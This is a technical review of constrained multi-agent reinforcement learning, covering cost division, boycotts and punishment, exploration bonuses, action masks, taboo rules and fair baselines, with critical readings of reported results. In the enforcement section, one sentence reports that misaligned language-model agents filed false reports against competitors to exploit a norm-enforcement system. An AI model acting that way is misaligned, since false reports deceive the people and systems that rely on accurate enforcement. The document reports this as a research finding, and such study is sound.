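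The CityLearn gain is also sensitive to the choice of settings. Cao and colleagues tried six neighbouring settings, changing the number of copies, how long they trained or how fast the shares adjust. In three of the six, welfare was lower than with equal shares, at −18.13, −19.03 and −20.67 thousand. All six exceeded the grid limit on average. Average welfare across these six and the main setting was −17.26 thousand, slightly worse than with equal shares. The search used the same three seeds as the main result, so some of the main setting's lead may be due to chance.

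Even the main setting complied only on average. The constrained quantity had a standard deviation of 7.48 kWh across three runs, so at least one run exceeded the limit by more than 4 kWh. By the same reasoning, at least one run with equal shares also exceeded the limit.

In MABIM, all three methods exceeded the first limit by 5% to 6% and met the second. LiRA improved welfare by 0.8% and came slightly closer to meeting the first limit. None of the methods produced a compliant policy, so the comparison doesn't show which would do best under the rule.

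In Harvest, the teams used only about half of the allowed cost. LiRA's team earned 18% more than the team with equal shares and had a slightly higher cost. The theorem can't explain this gain, because it concerns active constraints. The shares may have had little effect on training, since they only divide a penalty that should vanish when the cost is far below the limit. The penalty's multiplier started at 0.3 and changed by 0.05 per unit of difference from the limit. Unless the costs were rescaled, a cost 30 units below the limit would reduce the multiplier to zero in one update. Chance could also account for the gain of 7.54, since the standard deviation with equal shares was 12.22.

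LiRA's largest gain over equal shares was 29%, in MetaDrive, where it also had fewer safety events. Welfare varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 for both methods. LiRA's advantage over separate multipliers was only 5%. Its average was within the safety limit, but the reported variation implies that at least one of the six runs exceeded it.

LiRA also keeps each agent's share the same in every situation, which would be a problem in the corridor if the urgent package were sometimes on one robot and sometimes on the other. Related work on human behaviour treats responsibility more flexibly. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung, 2024) defines it as an agent's willingness to depart from its preferred action to avoid a collision. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*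 (2026) predicts a range of possible divisions from the current and past surroundings. Cao and colleagues note that shares that vary with the situation would be harder to learn, because the learner would have to find a function instead of a few numbers.

### Dividing cost by influence

*SafeDiSTL*, which applies to teams that share one reward, recalculates each agent's share of the cost at every step. It bases the share on how much that agent's action influenced the violation, whereas LiRA searches for the shares that give the highest welfare.

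The designer writes the rule in signal temporal logic, which gives each episode a margin that is positive if the team kept the rule and negative if the team broke it. When the team breaks the rule, the episode's cost is the size of the worst violation. The method adds this cost in increments during the episode, each time a violation exceeds the worst so far.

To divide an increment, *SafeDiSTL* needs a simulator whose equations it can differentiate. It calculates how much the episode's margin would change if one agent's action at that step changed slightly while the other recorded actions stayed the same. The calculation follows the effects through the rest of the episode, so it includes delayed ones. If zᵢ is the size of agent i's influence, then

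agent i's cost = N × increment × zᵢ / (sum of all agents' influences).

Suppose the worst violation grows by 2 in a team of four agents whose influences are 3, 1, 0 and 0. The agents' costs are then 6, 2, 0 and 0. These average 2, so the division leaves the team's cost unchanged. The multiplier depends on the team's cost, and the division affects only what each agent learns.

The calculation ignores the direction of each agent's influence. If one robot pushes a shared load towards an obstacle and another pushes equally hard to keep it away, both can receive the same cost. *SafeDiSTL* acknowledges this limitation and notes that preserving the total cost does not guarantee that the policy updates will, on average, match those from the undivided cost.

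#### Navigation

In the navigation test, four agents had to pass through gaps in two barriers and reach a common destination. They had to stay close enough to form a connected communication network, with no link needed for connectivity longer than 3.325 metres. Success required all four agents to be in the destination area for the last 20 steps of an episode. Each method was trained with six seeds, for 15 million steps per seed, and tested on 128 episodes per seed.

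The table includes two versions of the method that divide the cost equally among the agents. One uses the same peak cost as SafeDiSTL, and the other adds a cost for the violation at every step.

| Method | Return | Reached goal | Kept rule | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no constraint | 130.4 | 51.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| MACPO | 90.3 | 11.9% | 31.3% | 4.4% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 114.1 | 53.0% | 56.6% | 32.8% |
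| *SafeDiSTL* | 125.1 | 71.9% | 54.7% | 43.9% |
| Equal division, peak cost | 126.8 | 54.3% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Equal division, cost at every step | 39.6 | 12.6% | 90.4% | 12.0% |

The unconstrained team had the highest return, but SafeDiSTL's constrained team reached the goal most often, and its return was only 4% lower. The reward depends on the agents' average progress and on the fraction of them at the destination, so a team can earn a high reward even if one agent gets stuck, but that team doesn't count as reaching the goal. A rule that keeps the agents together makes it more likely that they arrive together. *SafeDiSTL* adds that grouping reduces accidental collisions with obstacles.

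The last row is the clearest measured case of equal penalties making every agent hold back. That team stayed connected in 90.4% of episodes but rarely reached the destination, and its agents finished an average of 5.3 metres away. With equal division and peak cost, the agents moved towards the goal but almost always broke the rule. Compared with that version, division by influence raised compliance from 2.6% to 54.7% and improved goal success, which is good evidence that the division itself helped here.

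How the multiplier was updated also mattered. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, the equal-division team with a cost at every step reached the goal in 61.3% of episodes but complied with the rule in only 12.0%.

#### Traffic

In the traffic test, six outer regions send vehicles to one another through a central region. Each region's agent controls how quickly its vehicles enter the centre, and the rule caps the number of vehicles there at about 8,786. Drivers complete more trips if the agents admit vehicles faster, but an overfull centre becomes congested. The table shows each result as a percentage of the unconstrained team's result. The results cover six seeds, each with 20 million steps and 1,000 test episodes.

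| Method | Completed trips | Time above the cap |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no constraint | 100% | 100% |
| MACPO | 47.6% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 42.5% | 0.9% |
| *SafeDiSTL* | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Equal division, peak cost | 78.6% | 0.5% |
| Equal division, cost at every step | 38.8% | 0.004% |

All the constrained teams spent almost no time above the cap, but they completed very different numbers of trips. They all had the same rule, so these differences come from how they learned.

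Equal division with the same peak cost did better than SafeDiSTL in this task, so division by influence doesn't explain SafeDiSTL's advantage over MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. The cost measure made a larger difference than the method of division. Replacing a cost at every step with the peak cost roughly doubled the number of trips under equal division. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian used a cost at every step, but they also trained a separate network for each agent, while the other methods shared one network.

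The equal-division result also limits how much of the loss the rule itself can cause. If the few violations that remained under equal division are negligible, a compliant team can complete at least 78.6% of the unconstrained team's trips, so the rule causes a loss of at most 21.4 percentage points. MAPPO-Lagrangian's loss was 57.5 points, so at least 36 of those points come from imperfect training.

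Even the remaining 21 points may overstate the effect of a real congestion limit. In *SafeDiSTL*'s traffic formula, flow through a region peaks at 6.3 vehicles per second with about 3,400 vehicles and drops to 0.5 with about 10,000. Because the formula is cubic, flow then rises again and passes its earlier peak at about 13,200 vehicles, whereas real roads don't recover from a jam when more cars arrive. If the simulator doesn't cap the number of vehicles, the unconstrained team could complete extra trips by sending enough vehicles into the centre to pass that point. This would fit the team's results, in which vehicles spent about 11 times as long in the centre as under SafeDiSTL and the team still completed 40% more trips.

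### When some agents do not comply

LiRA and SafeDiSTL both assume that every agent trains with the penalty it receives. In an open system such as a road network, some agents may ignore the rule because they gain by doing so.

Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019) proposed an early solution in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. A detector identifies violators, and the compliant agents then train on their own reward minus B times the violators' average reward, where B is the boycott ratio. They therefore learn to take resources that a violator would want. A higher B makes them give up more of their own reward to lower the violators' reward.

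In both main experiments, four compliant agents and one violator collected apples on a grid. The first experiment's rule banned taking more than three apples at a time. The second's required agents to train on a reward that discouraged taking many apples in quick succession. In the second experiment, the violator could collect apples faster than the other agents. The table shows the average number of apples per agent over 100 test episodes.

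| Boycott ratio | Compliant, rule 1 | Violator, rule 1 | Compliant, rule 2 | Violator, rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No violator | 984.7 | | 796.2 | 887.2 (complying) |
| 0 | 976.0 | 1063.3 | 795.5 | 1110.0 |
| 1 | 949.5 | 891.7 | 777.8 | 969.0 |
| 1.5 | 948.6 | 871.7 | 762.2 | 869.6 |
| 2 | 909.9 | 818.0 | 703.1 | 859.6 |

Without a boycott, the violator gained from breaking either rule. With a ratio of 1, the violator collected 891.7 apples by breaking the first rule and would have collected 984.7 by complying. In the second experiment, where the violator was stronger, it took a ratio of 1.5 to remove the gain.

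The boycott also hurt the compliant agents. Under the first rule, raising the ratio from 0 to 1 reduced the violator's harvest by 172 apples and the four compliant agents' combined harvest by 106, so the group's harvest fell by almost 6%. The agents could avoid this loss if the threat of a boycott persuaded the violator to comply. But the study fixed in advance which agents complied, so it didn't test whether a violator would learn to comply or whether the others would continue the boycott despite their losses. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a boycott that harms compliant agents could reduce their number.

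A third experiment tested whether two players should comply when eight other agents always did. Without a boycott, each player earned more by violating the rule, whatever the other did. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, both players also did better when both violated (844 apples each) than when both complied (728 each). With a boycott ratio of 2, a lone violator earned only 481 apples, and complying became the better choice, though by only about 5 apples if the other player violated.

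These results depend on favourable assumptions. At least 80% of agents complied, all agents could see what others collected, and the detector for the first rule made no mistakes. The second rule needed a trained classifier, which was more accurate when given longer records of behaviour. Sun and colleagues left open how detection errors would affect the boycott.

Later work lets agents learn when to punish. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) train self-interested agents that can give up reward to fine others. Each agent learns to predict which actions by others would reduce its reward. It then fines more harmful actions more heavily, and punishes less often if earlier fines have not made those actions less frequent.

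In a game with five agents, each agent can put 1 unit into a pool, which is tripled and then divided equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own unit and so loses 0.4. If each of the other four agents fines anyone who doesn't contribute, a fine of just over 0.1 should be enough. In training, agents cooperated fully at every tested cost to the punisher only when the fine was at least 0.3. A fine of 0.2 failed if the punisher had to pay 0.5 or more to impose it. A fine that is large enough for perfectly rational agents can therefore be too small for agents that are still learning.

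Tang and colleagues tested the method on four more complex games with five seeds each. Ordinary learners with an added punishment action often failed to cooperate. Removing the network that identifies harmful actions reduced the group's reward by at least 73% in every game. Removing the mechanism that adjusts how often agents punish reduced it by less than 0.2%. This reward excludes fines and the penalty for imposing them, so it doesn't measure how much the adjustment reduces the punishers' losses.

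Language-model agents also respond to enforcement. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on collective rewards. Its contributions in a public goods game collapsed partway through training, but stayed near the maximum when agents could punish one another. But Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* that misaligned agents abused enforcement by filing false reports against competitors, and that keeping a record of each agent's reliability made enforcement harder to exploit.

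## Exploring and learning under a rule

A rule can forbid good policies, which causes the unavoidable loss, or it can stop agents from finding good policies that are allowed, which adds to the learner's shortfall. Papers often describe both as the constraint hurting performance, but each requires different evidence. Finding one compliant policy with a higher return than the learned one, by any method, is enough to show that training contributed to the loss. Ritz and colleagues found such a policy by waiting until halfway through training to penalize agents for ignoring the emergency signal.

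A penalty makes agents try risky actions less often, including actions that would be useful once the agents had learned to do them safely. The effect is larger when a task needs several agents at once. Suppose four rovers have to inspect a site together, and each independently spends 20% of its time there while exploring. All four are present 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). If a collision penalty halves each rover's time at the site, all four are present only 0.01% of the time, a sixteenth as often. A rover that could inspect the site alone would be there half as often.

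An agent is also less likely to keep exploring if its teammates stop. If three of the four rovers stop visiting the site, the fourth can't earn anything there and will probably stop too. According to *Co2PO* (2026), a paper on a method for coordinating agents under constraints, overly cautious updates can suppress learning before a team discovers good joint behaviour.

### Rewarding variety in what agents observe

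*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024) presents E2C, a method intended to keep constrained teams exploring. E2C combines MAPPO-Lagrangian with a bonus for varied observations, which rewards an agent for reaching situations that look new to it. Many learners already have a bonus for policy entropy, which encourages agents to choose actions more randomly. But random moves can cause collisions, and an agent can move randomly without getting far from where it started.

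In the rover task, the bonus for an observation is 1 divided by the number of times the agent has had that observation in the episode. In the other tasks, the bonus grows with the distance between the current observation and the agent's earlier ones.

Aydeniz and colleagues tested E2C with limits for each agent and with one team limit equal to the sum of the individual limits. They ran each method 10 times. In the table, "constrained MAPPO" is MAPPO-Lagrangian, with and without a bonus for policy entropy.

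| Task | Rule | Compared with | Result for E2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 rovers, 3 or 4 needed at each site | Collisions, team limits of 20 to 75 | Unconstrained MAPPO | Similar reward, about half the cost |
| 6 rovers, 2 needed at each site | Collisions, limit of 2 | Constrained MAPPO | Much higher reward, slightly higher cost than the version without policy entropy |
| Three games with 3 agents and a learning adversary | Collisions | Constrained MAPPO | Similar reward in one game, better results in two |
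| Simulated ant and two-legged robot | Hazards, limits of 5 and 20 | Constrained MAPPO | Higher reward, lower cost |

The claim that E2C reduces unsafe behaviour by up to 50% seems to come from the first row. That row compares E2C with a team that had no reason to avoid collisions, so the figure doesn't show that E2C is safer than other constrained methods. The limits were also loose, with the highest allowing at least 7.5 collisions per rover in an episode of at most 80 steps. *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (2025), a short conference version by the same researchers, repeats the 50% claim but compares E2C only with a constrained baseline, in two of the games.

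Similar reward in the first row doesn't show that the rule is harmless either. The unconstrained team apparently had no observation bonus, so the bonus may have made up for a loss that the rule caused. Separating the two effects would require also training an unconstrained team with the bonus. If the bonus helped constrained teams more than unconstrained ones, this would support the claim that the rule suppresses exploration. If it helped both equally, it would be a better way to learn the task with or without the rule.

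The second explanation is plausible for the rovers. They receive the team reward only at the end of an episode, and Aydeniz and colleagues scaled the bonus by the value of the sites the rovers observed. The rovers could therefore also learn from the bonus which places mattered, which would help a team with or without a rule.

Aydeniz and colleagues inferred exploration from reward and did not report it, although the statistics behind the bonus would have measured it directly. Their clearest evidence about behaviour comes from two of the games, in which constrained MAPPO agents stayed still early in training to avoid collisions and then failed the task. This resembles the StarCraft teams that avoided combat under a high penalty. The behaviour may also depend on the starting penalty, which is unclear because the list of settings gives a multiplier of 1 but the pseudocode starts it at 0.

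With more rovers, teams performed better under one shared limit than under separate limits. This may partly be because a shared limit allows more policies, since one rover can exceed its share if the others stay below theirs. The shared-limit version also estimated cost from all the agents' information, which may have improved learning. In the games with an adversary, the two versions mostly performed alike.

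An exploration bonus can also draw agents away from the task. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) addresses this by maximising the bonus under the constraint that the team's task return does not fall.

### When a mask removes the learning signal

A mask sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero and divides the rest among the permitted ones. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, describes a failure that can occur when only one action remains. The experiments used a single agent trained by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. After each action, the method changes the policy in the direction

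(later reward − a baseline) × ∇ log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. If the mask permits only one action, its probability is 1 whatever the weights are. The logarithm of 1 is 0, and so is its gradient. The agent therefore learns nothing about its policy from that step, however good or bad the outcome.

Liu derived the rules from the agent's own behaviour. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, Liu divided the possible states into 256 cells. If the agent had chosen one action in a cell at least 8 times, and in at least 70% of its visits, that action became the rule for the cell. The mask then forced the agent to follow it.

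Every 50 episodes, Liu's system re-derived the rules from all the data so far, including the forced actions. Suppose an agent has pushed left in 8 of 11 visits to a cell, or 73%. If the rule then forces it left on the next 89 visits, the record shows 97 left pushes in 100 visits. The rule now looks much better supported, although the agent has learned nothing new about pushing right. On average, the mask had generated 68% of the observations behind the final rules. Across eight seeds and six rounds of updates, the system never withdrew a rule or changed the action it required.

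The table shows average scores over 20 test episodes per seed. The maximum is 500.

| Seed | No mask | Mask in training and testing | Mask in training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 500.0 | 182.3 | 127.8 |
| 29 | 131.0 | 293.5 | 365.1 |
| 43 | 153.8 | 500.0 | 217.9 |
| 71 | 130.2 | 387.1 | 237.6 |
| 101 | 201.3 | 149.2 | 80.0 |
| 149 | 500.0 | 96.1 | 486.4 |
| 211 | 500.0 | 403.2 | 120.8 |
| 307 | 500.0 | 161.2 | 165.4 |
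| Mean | 327.0 | 271.6 | 225.1 |

All four agents that reached the maximum score without the mask did worse with it, but they couldn't have scored higher. Three of the other four did better with the mask. The average drop of 55 points in the third column has a standard error of about 102, so these eight seeds don't establish that the mask lowers scores on average. In the second task, Acrobot, every agent got the lowest possible score with and without the mask, so the results can't show whether the mask is harmful there.

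The last column helps separate restricted behaviour from failed learning. The agents on seeds 149 and 211 had both reached 500 without the mask. On seed 149, the network had learned to score 486.4 by itself, but the rules blocked good actions and reduced the score to 96.1. On seed 211, the rules had guided the network in training, and it scored only 120.8 when they were removed because it had not learned to act well without them.

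Liu also measured exploration directly, using the effective number of cells the agent visited. This is 2^H, where H is the entropy, in bits, of the agent's visits across the cells. An agent that divides its time equally among 50 cells scores 50, and one that spends nearly all its time in a single cell scores close to 1. During training, the mask lowered this number in seven of the eight seeds.

But less exploration did not reliably mean worse learning, so a drop in the exploration measure is a reason to investigate, not proof of harm. On seed 149, the measure halved from 91.1 to 45.4, yet the network learned to play almost perfectly. On seed 211, the network's score fell by 379 points even though the measure rose from 53.1 to 60.4.

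The zero gradient also occurs in teams whose learners calculate action probabilities after masking. MAPPO, for example, uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and this ratio stays at 1 if the mask permits only that action. A shield that leaves an agent one safe action can therefore stop that agent's policy from learning at that step, while teammates with several permitted actions continue to learn. This does little harm if the shield's choice is right and the shield stays in place after training, but it matters more if the designer later removes or changes the shield.

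The self-confirming loop does not arise under a collision ban that a designer fixes in advance, because training data can't change the ban. A similar loop could arise if a team retrained a violation detector on data from which its own mask had removed the suspicious actions. The CartPole losses are also weak evidence of how much teams would lose, since the experiment had one agent and took its rules from that agent's habits, not from a compliance requirement.

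### When a rule makes learning easier

A penalty can help agents learn about a harm if it comes before the harm affects their task reward. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in a simulated foraging game in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020). Twelve self-interested agents learned together, with eight playing in each episode of 1,000 steps. They collected 24 types of berry and earned 4 points per berry. One type was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent began earning only 1 point per berry.

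The delay made the poison hard to identify, because an agent could eat many other berries before the effect began. Training also split each agent's experience into stretches of 100 steps, and the effects never began in the same stretch in which the agent ate the poison, which probably made the connection even harder to learn. Without a rule, the agents did not learn to avoid the poisonous berry.

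In a second condition, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it appeared to the others in a different colour. Any agent could spend 20 points to fine another agent 35, and made a net gain of 15 if the target had broken the taboo. An agent that ate the poison could therefore lose the value of almost nine berries soon afterwards, instead of suffering a vague loss much later. Agents learned to avoid the poison, and Köster and colleagues report in a later version of the study that total reward was higher with the taboo than without it, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment.

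In the third condition, a harmless berry was also taboo. Agents ate more forbidden berries at first, but later ate fewer than agents with only the poison taboo. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared total reward in 30 separately trained populations. The extra taboo produced significantly higher reward in the third and fourth periods (p = 0.0005 and p = 0.003), and both differences remained significant after correction for ten comparisons. The advantage did not last until the end of training. If training had stopped after the fourth period, the researchers would have concluded that the pointless rule improves performance, when it only speeds up learning.

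Their explanation is that agents have to learn to punish accurately before others can learn to comply. The skill of catching and fining a violator transfers from one taboo to another, so the second taboo gives agents more practice. Some populations with only the poison taboo later went back to punishing innocent agents, which loses the group 55 points each time, but populations with both taboos did not.

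The benefit of the extra taboo varied with the number of players, the number of berry types and the delay before the poison took effect. It tended to be larger in bigger groups and on harder versions of the task, but not consistently. It was largest with eight players, the standard setting, but Köster and colleagues had used the results from that setting to choose which training periods to compare, which may have favoured that setting.

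*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), the later journal version, shares its basic game and most of its researchers with the earlier one, so it is not an independent replication. The experiment also rewarded agents for punishing, whereas a Lagrangian method subtracts a penalty automatically. Automatic penalties can provide the same early warning about poison, but they give agents no enforcement skill to practise. The result for the harmless berry is therefore unlikely to carry over to ordinary constrained training.

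Rules might also help by making teammates more predictable. Each agent has to adapt while the others are still changing their behaviour. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, enforce safety in a low-level controller and train agents only on higher-level decisions. They say this makes the learning problem stationary, meaning it doesn't keep shifting during training, and they report competitive performance with nearly perfect safety. This result doesn't show that the rule itself helped, because the whole design differs from the methods it was compared with.

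### Choosing when to apply the rule and what to record

The experiments suggest introducing a cost early when it helps agents learn something useful about the task, and later when it mainly penalizes their early mistakes. The poison taboo and the casualty cost in StarCraft fit the first case, and the factory's emergency signal fits the second. This distinction is an inference, since none of the studies varied both the type of cost and its timing. Introducing a cost late also requires a setting where violations during training do no damage, such as a simulator.

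An agent that first meets a rule late in training may have stopped trying alternatives. Raising the exploration rate at that point, as Ritz and colleagues did, is a sensible precaution.

A team's skill at the task limits how fast the multiplier λ should rise. Suppose an untrained team succeeds in 5% of its attempts, receives a reward of 10 for each success, and collides in half of its attempts. Its average return per attempt is 0.05 × 10 − 0.5λ, which is positive only if λ is below 1. Once the team succeeds in 80% of attempts and collides in 10%, the average return is positive for any λ below 80. A multiplier that is easily low enough for a trained team may therefore stop an untrained one from attempting the task.

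With E2C's step size of 0.05, a cost 20 units above the limit raises λ by 1 in one update, unless the learner rescales the cost first. The untrained team in the example would then have no incentive to continue. A designer can estimate success and collision rates from an unconstrained run, then choose a step size that keeps λ below the break-even point while the team learns the task. This procedure is also an inference. It is consistent with Shmueli and Shperberg's finding that a tenfold larger step size reduced reward under a speed limit, but their StarCraft results show that a multiplier can also rise too slowly when the cost helps agents learn.

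The table lists measurements that can reveal shrinking exploration before the final return does.

| What to record during training | Warning sign | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of situations visited | It falls well below that of an unconstrained team at the same stage | Liu measured it for one agent |
| How often agents attempt the joint actions the task needs | Attempts stop before the first successes | Inference from the rover example |
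| Share of time agents spend standing still | It rises as collisions fall | Aydeniz and colleagues saw this behaviour in failed teams |
| Share of steps with only one permitted action | It is high in situations that matter for the task | Liu found 37% to 74% in CartPole |
| Multiplier, success rate and violation rate together | The multiplier rises while the success rate stays near zero | Inference from the break-even calculation |

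For a team, the first measurement should cover joint situations as well as individual ones. Two robots may each visit a doorway often but never at the same time, so their separate records would show good coverage even though they never try the joint action that opens the door. Test episodes are a poor substitute for training data in this measurement, because in Liu's tests an agent that failed early could visit more cells than a skilled one that kept the pole steady.

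## Checking whether a reported loss of performance is real

Suppose a study reports that a collision ban reduced a team's return by 15%. The ban may explain only part of that gap, which combines the loss the ban makes unavoidable with how far each of the two learners fell short of the best policy available to it. A reader can narrow down the causes by checking, in order, whether the two teams had the same learner, reward and tuning, whether they trained equally long, how the loss changes with the collision limit, whether chance could have produced it, and whether the task could have revealed a loss at all. A claim that a rule had no effect on performance needs the same checks.

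### The same learner, reward and tuning

The simplest fair baseline is the constrained learner with its weight on cost fixed at zero. Shmueli and Shperberg trained such a baseline for CA-MAMBA. In many studies, however, the constrained team differs from its baseline in more than the weight on cost. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, measured their method's advantage under two protocols, one that gave the competing methods different rewards and one that gave them the same reward.

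Their task is a simulated communications network in which 20 ground users share six satellites and four drones. In each time slot, a user receives a computing job with probability 0.8. The user's agent decides whether to process the job locally or send part of it to a satellite or drone, how much to send, and how much bandwidth to request. A job succeeds if it finishes within 0.15 seconds and the chosen satellite or drone stays in reach throughout the transmission. Choosing one that is out of reach counts as a coverage violation.

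VERA adds two components to a learner with a policy update similar to MAPPO's. Each agent learns to predict whether its action is feasible from inputs such as the remaining contact time and the time left before the deadline. During training, the simulator scores eight candidate actions for an agent while holding the other agents' requests fixed, and the agent learns to favour candidates that score above the average of the eight.

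The full method also changes the reward. The ordinary reward increases with success, speed and low energy use. VERA's reward gives success more weight, adds bonuses for reaching certain success rates, and subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of coverage violations. In the table, AB-MAPPO is a MAPPO variant with an attention mechanism and a different distribution over actions.

| Protocol | Method | Jobs completed | Coverage violations |
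|---|---|---|---|
| VERA has its own reward, 5 seeds | VERA | 55.3% | 0.5% |
| | AB-MAPPO | 50.7% | 45.3% |
| | MAPPO | 26.4% | 69.5% |
| | Tuned constrained MAPPO | 40.2% | 33.7% |
| | MAPPO with an exact feasibility mask | 56.7% | 0.05% |
| Same reward, 10 seeds | VERA | 56.0% | 0.5% |
| | AB-MAPPO | 47.3% | 52.7% |

Under the first protocol, VERA's lead of 4.7 points over AB-MAPPO could have come from the method or from the reward. Under the second, both learners received the same reward for what they did in the network. VERA led by 8.74 points, with a 95% interval of 3.20 to 14.97, and its violations were 52.19 points lower. The different reward therefore doesn't explain the lead. AB-MAPPO completed slightly fewer jobs with VERA's reward than with the ordinary one, though that difference is within the noise.

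VERA and AB-MAPPO are still not fully matched. VERA's agents received extra reward for predicting feasibility accurately and for acting consistently with those predictions. When Yin and colleagues removed this extra reward in a five-seed test, success fell from 54.6% to 37.1%. VERA also had the simulator score candidate actions, which AB-MAPPO did not, so the two methods used the simulator unequally even though they trained for the same number of episodes. The second protocol separates the effect of the whole method from that of the reward for performance, but it doesn't show which part of the method helped.

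Yin and colleagues trained agents with and without the candidate comparison, using four versions of the feasibility prediction and ten seeds each. The comparison raised success by 14.2 to 16.5 points in every version. Even when the prediction network learned random targets, the agents completed 52.5% of jobs, compared with 53.4% when it learned meaningful ones. Most of VERA's advantage therefore comes from a better way of judging individual actions.

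An improvement of this size could easily hide the effect of a rule. If a rule lowered success by 10 points and only the constrained team used the candidate comparison, the constrained team would still have the higher success rate. A fair test would use the comparison for both teams or for neither.

A study should also use the same measure of performance for both teams. Suppose an unconstrained team makes 10 deliveries with 4 collisions, and a constrained team makes 8 with none. If the study subtracts 1 point per collision before reporting scores, the constrained team appears to perform better, 8 to 6. The study should apply the penalty only in training and report deliveries and collisions separately. Yin and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing success and violation rates, whose definitions don't depend on the reward.

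Unequal tuning can distort the result in either direction. Yin and colleagues tried nine settings for their constrained baseline, varying its starting penalty, its limit and the speed of its multiplier, then retrained the best one on five seeds. Retraining matters because the best of several noisy results is usually partly lucky. If nine settings are equally good and each measured average has a standard error of 3 points, the best will look about 4.5 points better than it is. A study that searches nine settings for one team and uses defaults for the other can create or hide a loss of that size. The choice of settings can matter even more, as in LiRA's result on the building task, where three of six neighbouring settings turned a gain into a loss.

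### Equal training

If a constrained team has not finished learning, its poor performance can be mistaken for an effect of the rule. Shmueli and Shperberg trained two constrained baselines on their simulated robots for 10 million steps and reported results after both 1 million and 10 million. Every policy in the table had the same limit of 25 speeding steps per episode, and each stayed within it on average.

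| Robot | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 1 million | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 10 million | MACPO, 1 million | MACPO, 10 million | CA-MAMBA, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, two agents | 439 | 1,580 | 268 | 798 | 1,836 |
| Ant, four agents | 562 | 1,866 | 374 | 1,287 | 1,574 |
| HalfCheetah, two agents | 791 | 1,141 | 207 | 1,374 | 2,527 |

On the two-agent Ant, MAPPO-Lagrangian's reward was 72% lower after 1 million steps than after 10 million, under the same speed limit. Researchers who compared the constrained team at 1 million steps with a fully trained baseline would wrongly attribute that difference to the limit.

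The early cost figures are easy to misread in this way. After 1 million steps, MAPPO-Lagrangian averaged only 0.1 speeding steps per episode because, as Shmueli and Shperberg explain, its policies had not yet learned to move. Their low reward at that stage is therefore not evidence that obeying the speed limit reduced performance.

The multiplier, which sets the weight on cost, can help to detect when a rule is not the cause of a reported loss. In CA-MAMBA's runs on the four-agent Ant with a limit of 25, the team never reached the limit and the multiplier stayed at zero, so the policy updates were the same as those of a team without the rule. If a separately trained baseline had earned more reward, the cause would have been chance or some other difference in training. But even if the multiplier is zero at 1 million steps, the rule could still have an effect later, when the robot can run faster.

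On the two-agent Ant, the rule did begin to constrain the team during training. After 100,000 steps, CA-MAMBA had an average cost of zero and a reward of 836. Cost and reward were 6.8 and 1,086 after 500,000 steps, 82.9 and 1,794 after 800,000, and 17.4 and 1,836 after 1 million. At 500,000 steps the team complied mainly because it was slow, and at 800,000 it was fast but broke the rule. Only the last of the four policies was both fast and within the limit. Reward did not fall as cost came down between 800,000 and 1 million steps, though continued learning may have offset a loss from slowing down.

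The StarCraft experiments show how much more training one learner may need than another. Shmueli and Shperberg recorded CA-MAMBA's results after 100,000 steps for each of 24 combinations of map and casualty limit. They then checked MAPPO-Lagrangian at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 times as many steps to find when it first had at least the same win rate and no higher cost.

Excluding one combination in which CA-MAMBA never won, there are 23 cases. MAPPO-Lagrangian caught up at 5 times the steps in three of them, at 10 times in seven, at 20 times in three and at 50 times in five, and it did not catch up in the other five. The median is 20 times the steps, but there was no checkpoint between 10 and 20, so the median case could have caught up anywhere in that range. The two limits on each map are closely related tests, so the 23 cases provide less evidence than 23 independent tests would.

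The individual results are more useful than the median for judging the effect of a rule. On the map 8m, with a limit of zero casualties, MAPPO-Lagrangian won no battles after 100,000 training steps, 61% after 1 million and nearly all of them after 5 million. Depending on when training stopped, these results could support the claim that a casualty limit makes winning impossible or that it has no effect on winning.

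A comparison at equal training should also specify whether training is measured in steps or hours. CA-MAMBA took about 16 hours to train for 100,000 steps on 8m, while MAPPO-Lagrangian took about 6 hours for 1 million steps and 33 hours for 5 million. In 16 hours, MAPPO-Lagrangian could have trained for about 2.5 million steps. Steps are the better unit when each one uses a real robot, and hours may be better when simulation is fast. The choice also matters when a constrained team uses an extra cost network or a shield that slows each step. A study can avoid much of the ambiguity by plotting both teams' returns over training and continuing until both stop rising.

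### More than one limit

Testing several limits rather than just one can help show whether a slightly looser rule would recover most of the lost performance, but only if the team changes its behavior when the limit changes. The next table gives the two baselines' results after 10 million steps under the loose limit of 25 and a tighter one.

| Robot and tight limit | Learner | Reward, limit 25 | Cost, limit 25 | Reward, tight limit | Cost, tight limit |
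|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, two agents, 0.2 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,580 | 1.4 | 1,549 | 0.13 |
| | MACPO | 798 | 10.5 | 859 | 1.21 |
| Ant, four agents, 1 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,866 | 0.1 | 1,723 | 0.43 |
| | MACPO | 1,287 | 23.6 | 1,098 | 3.36 |
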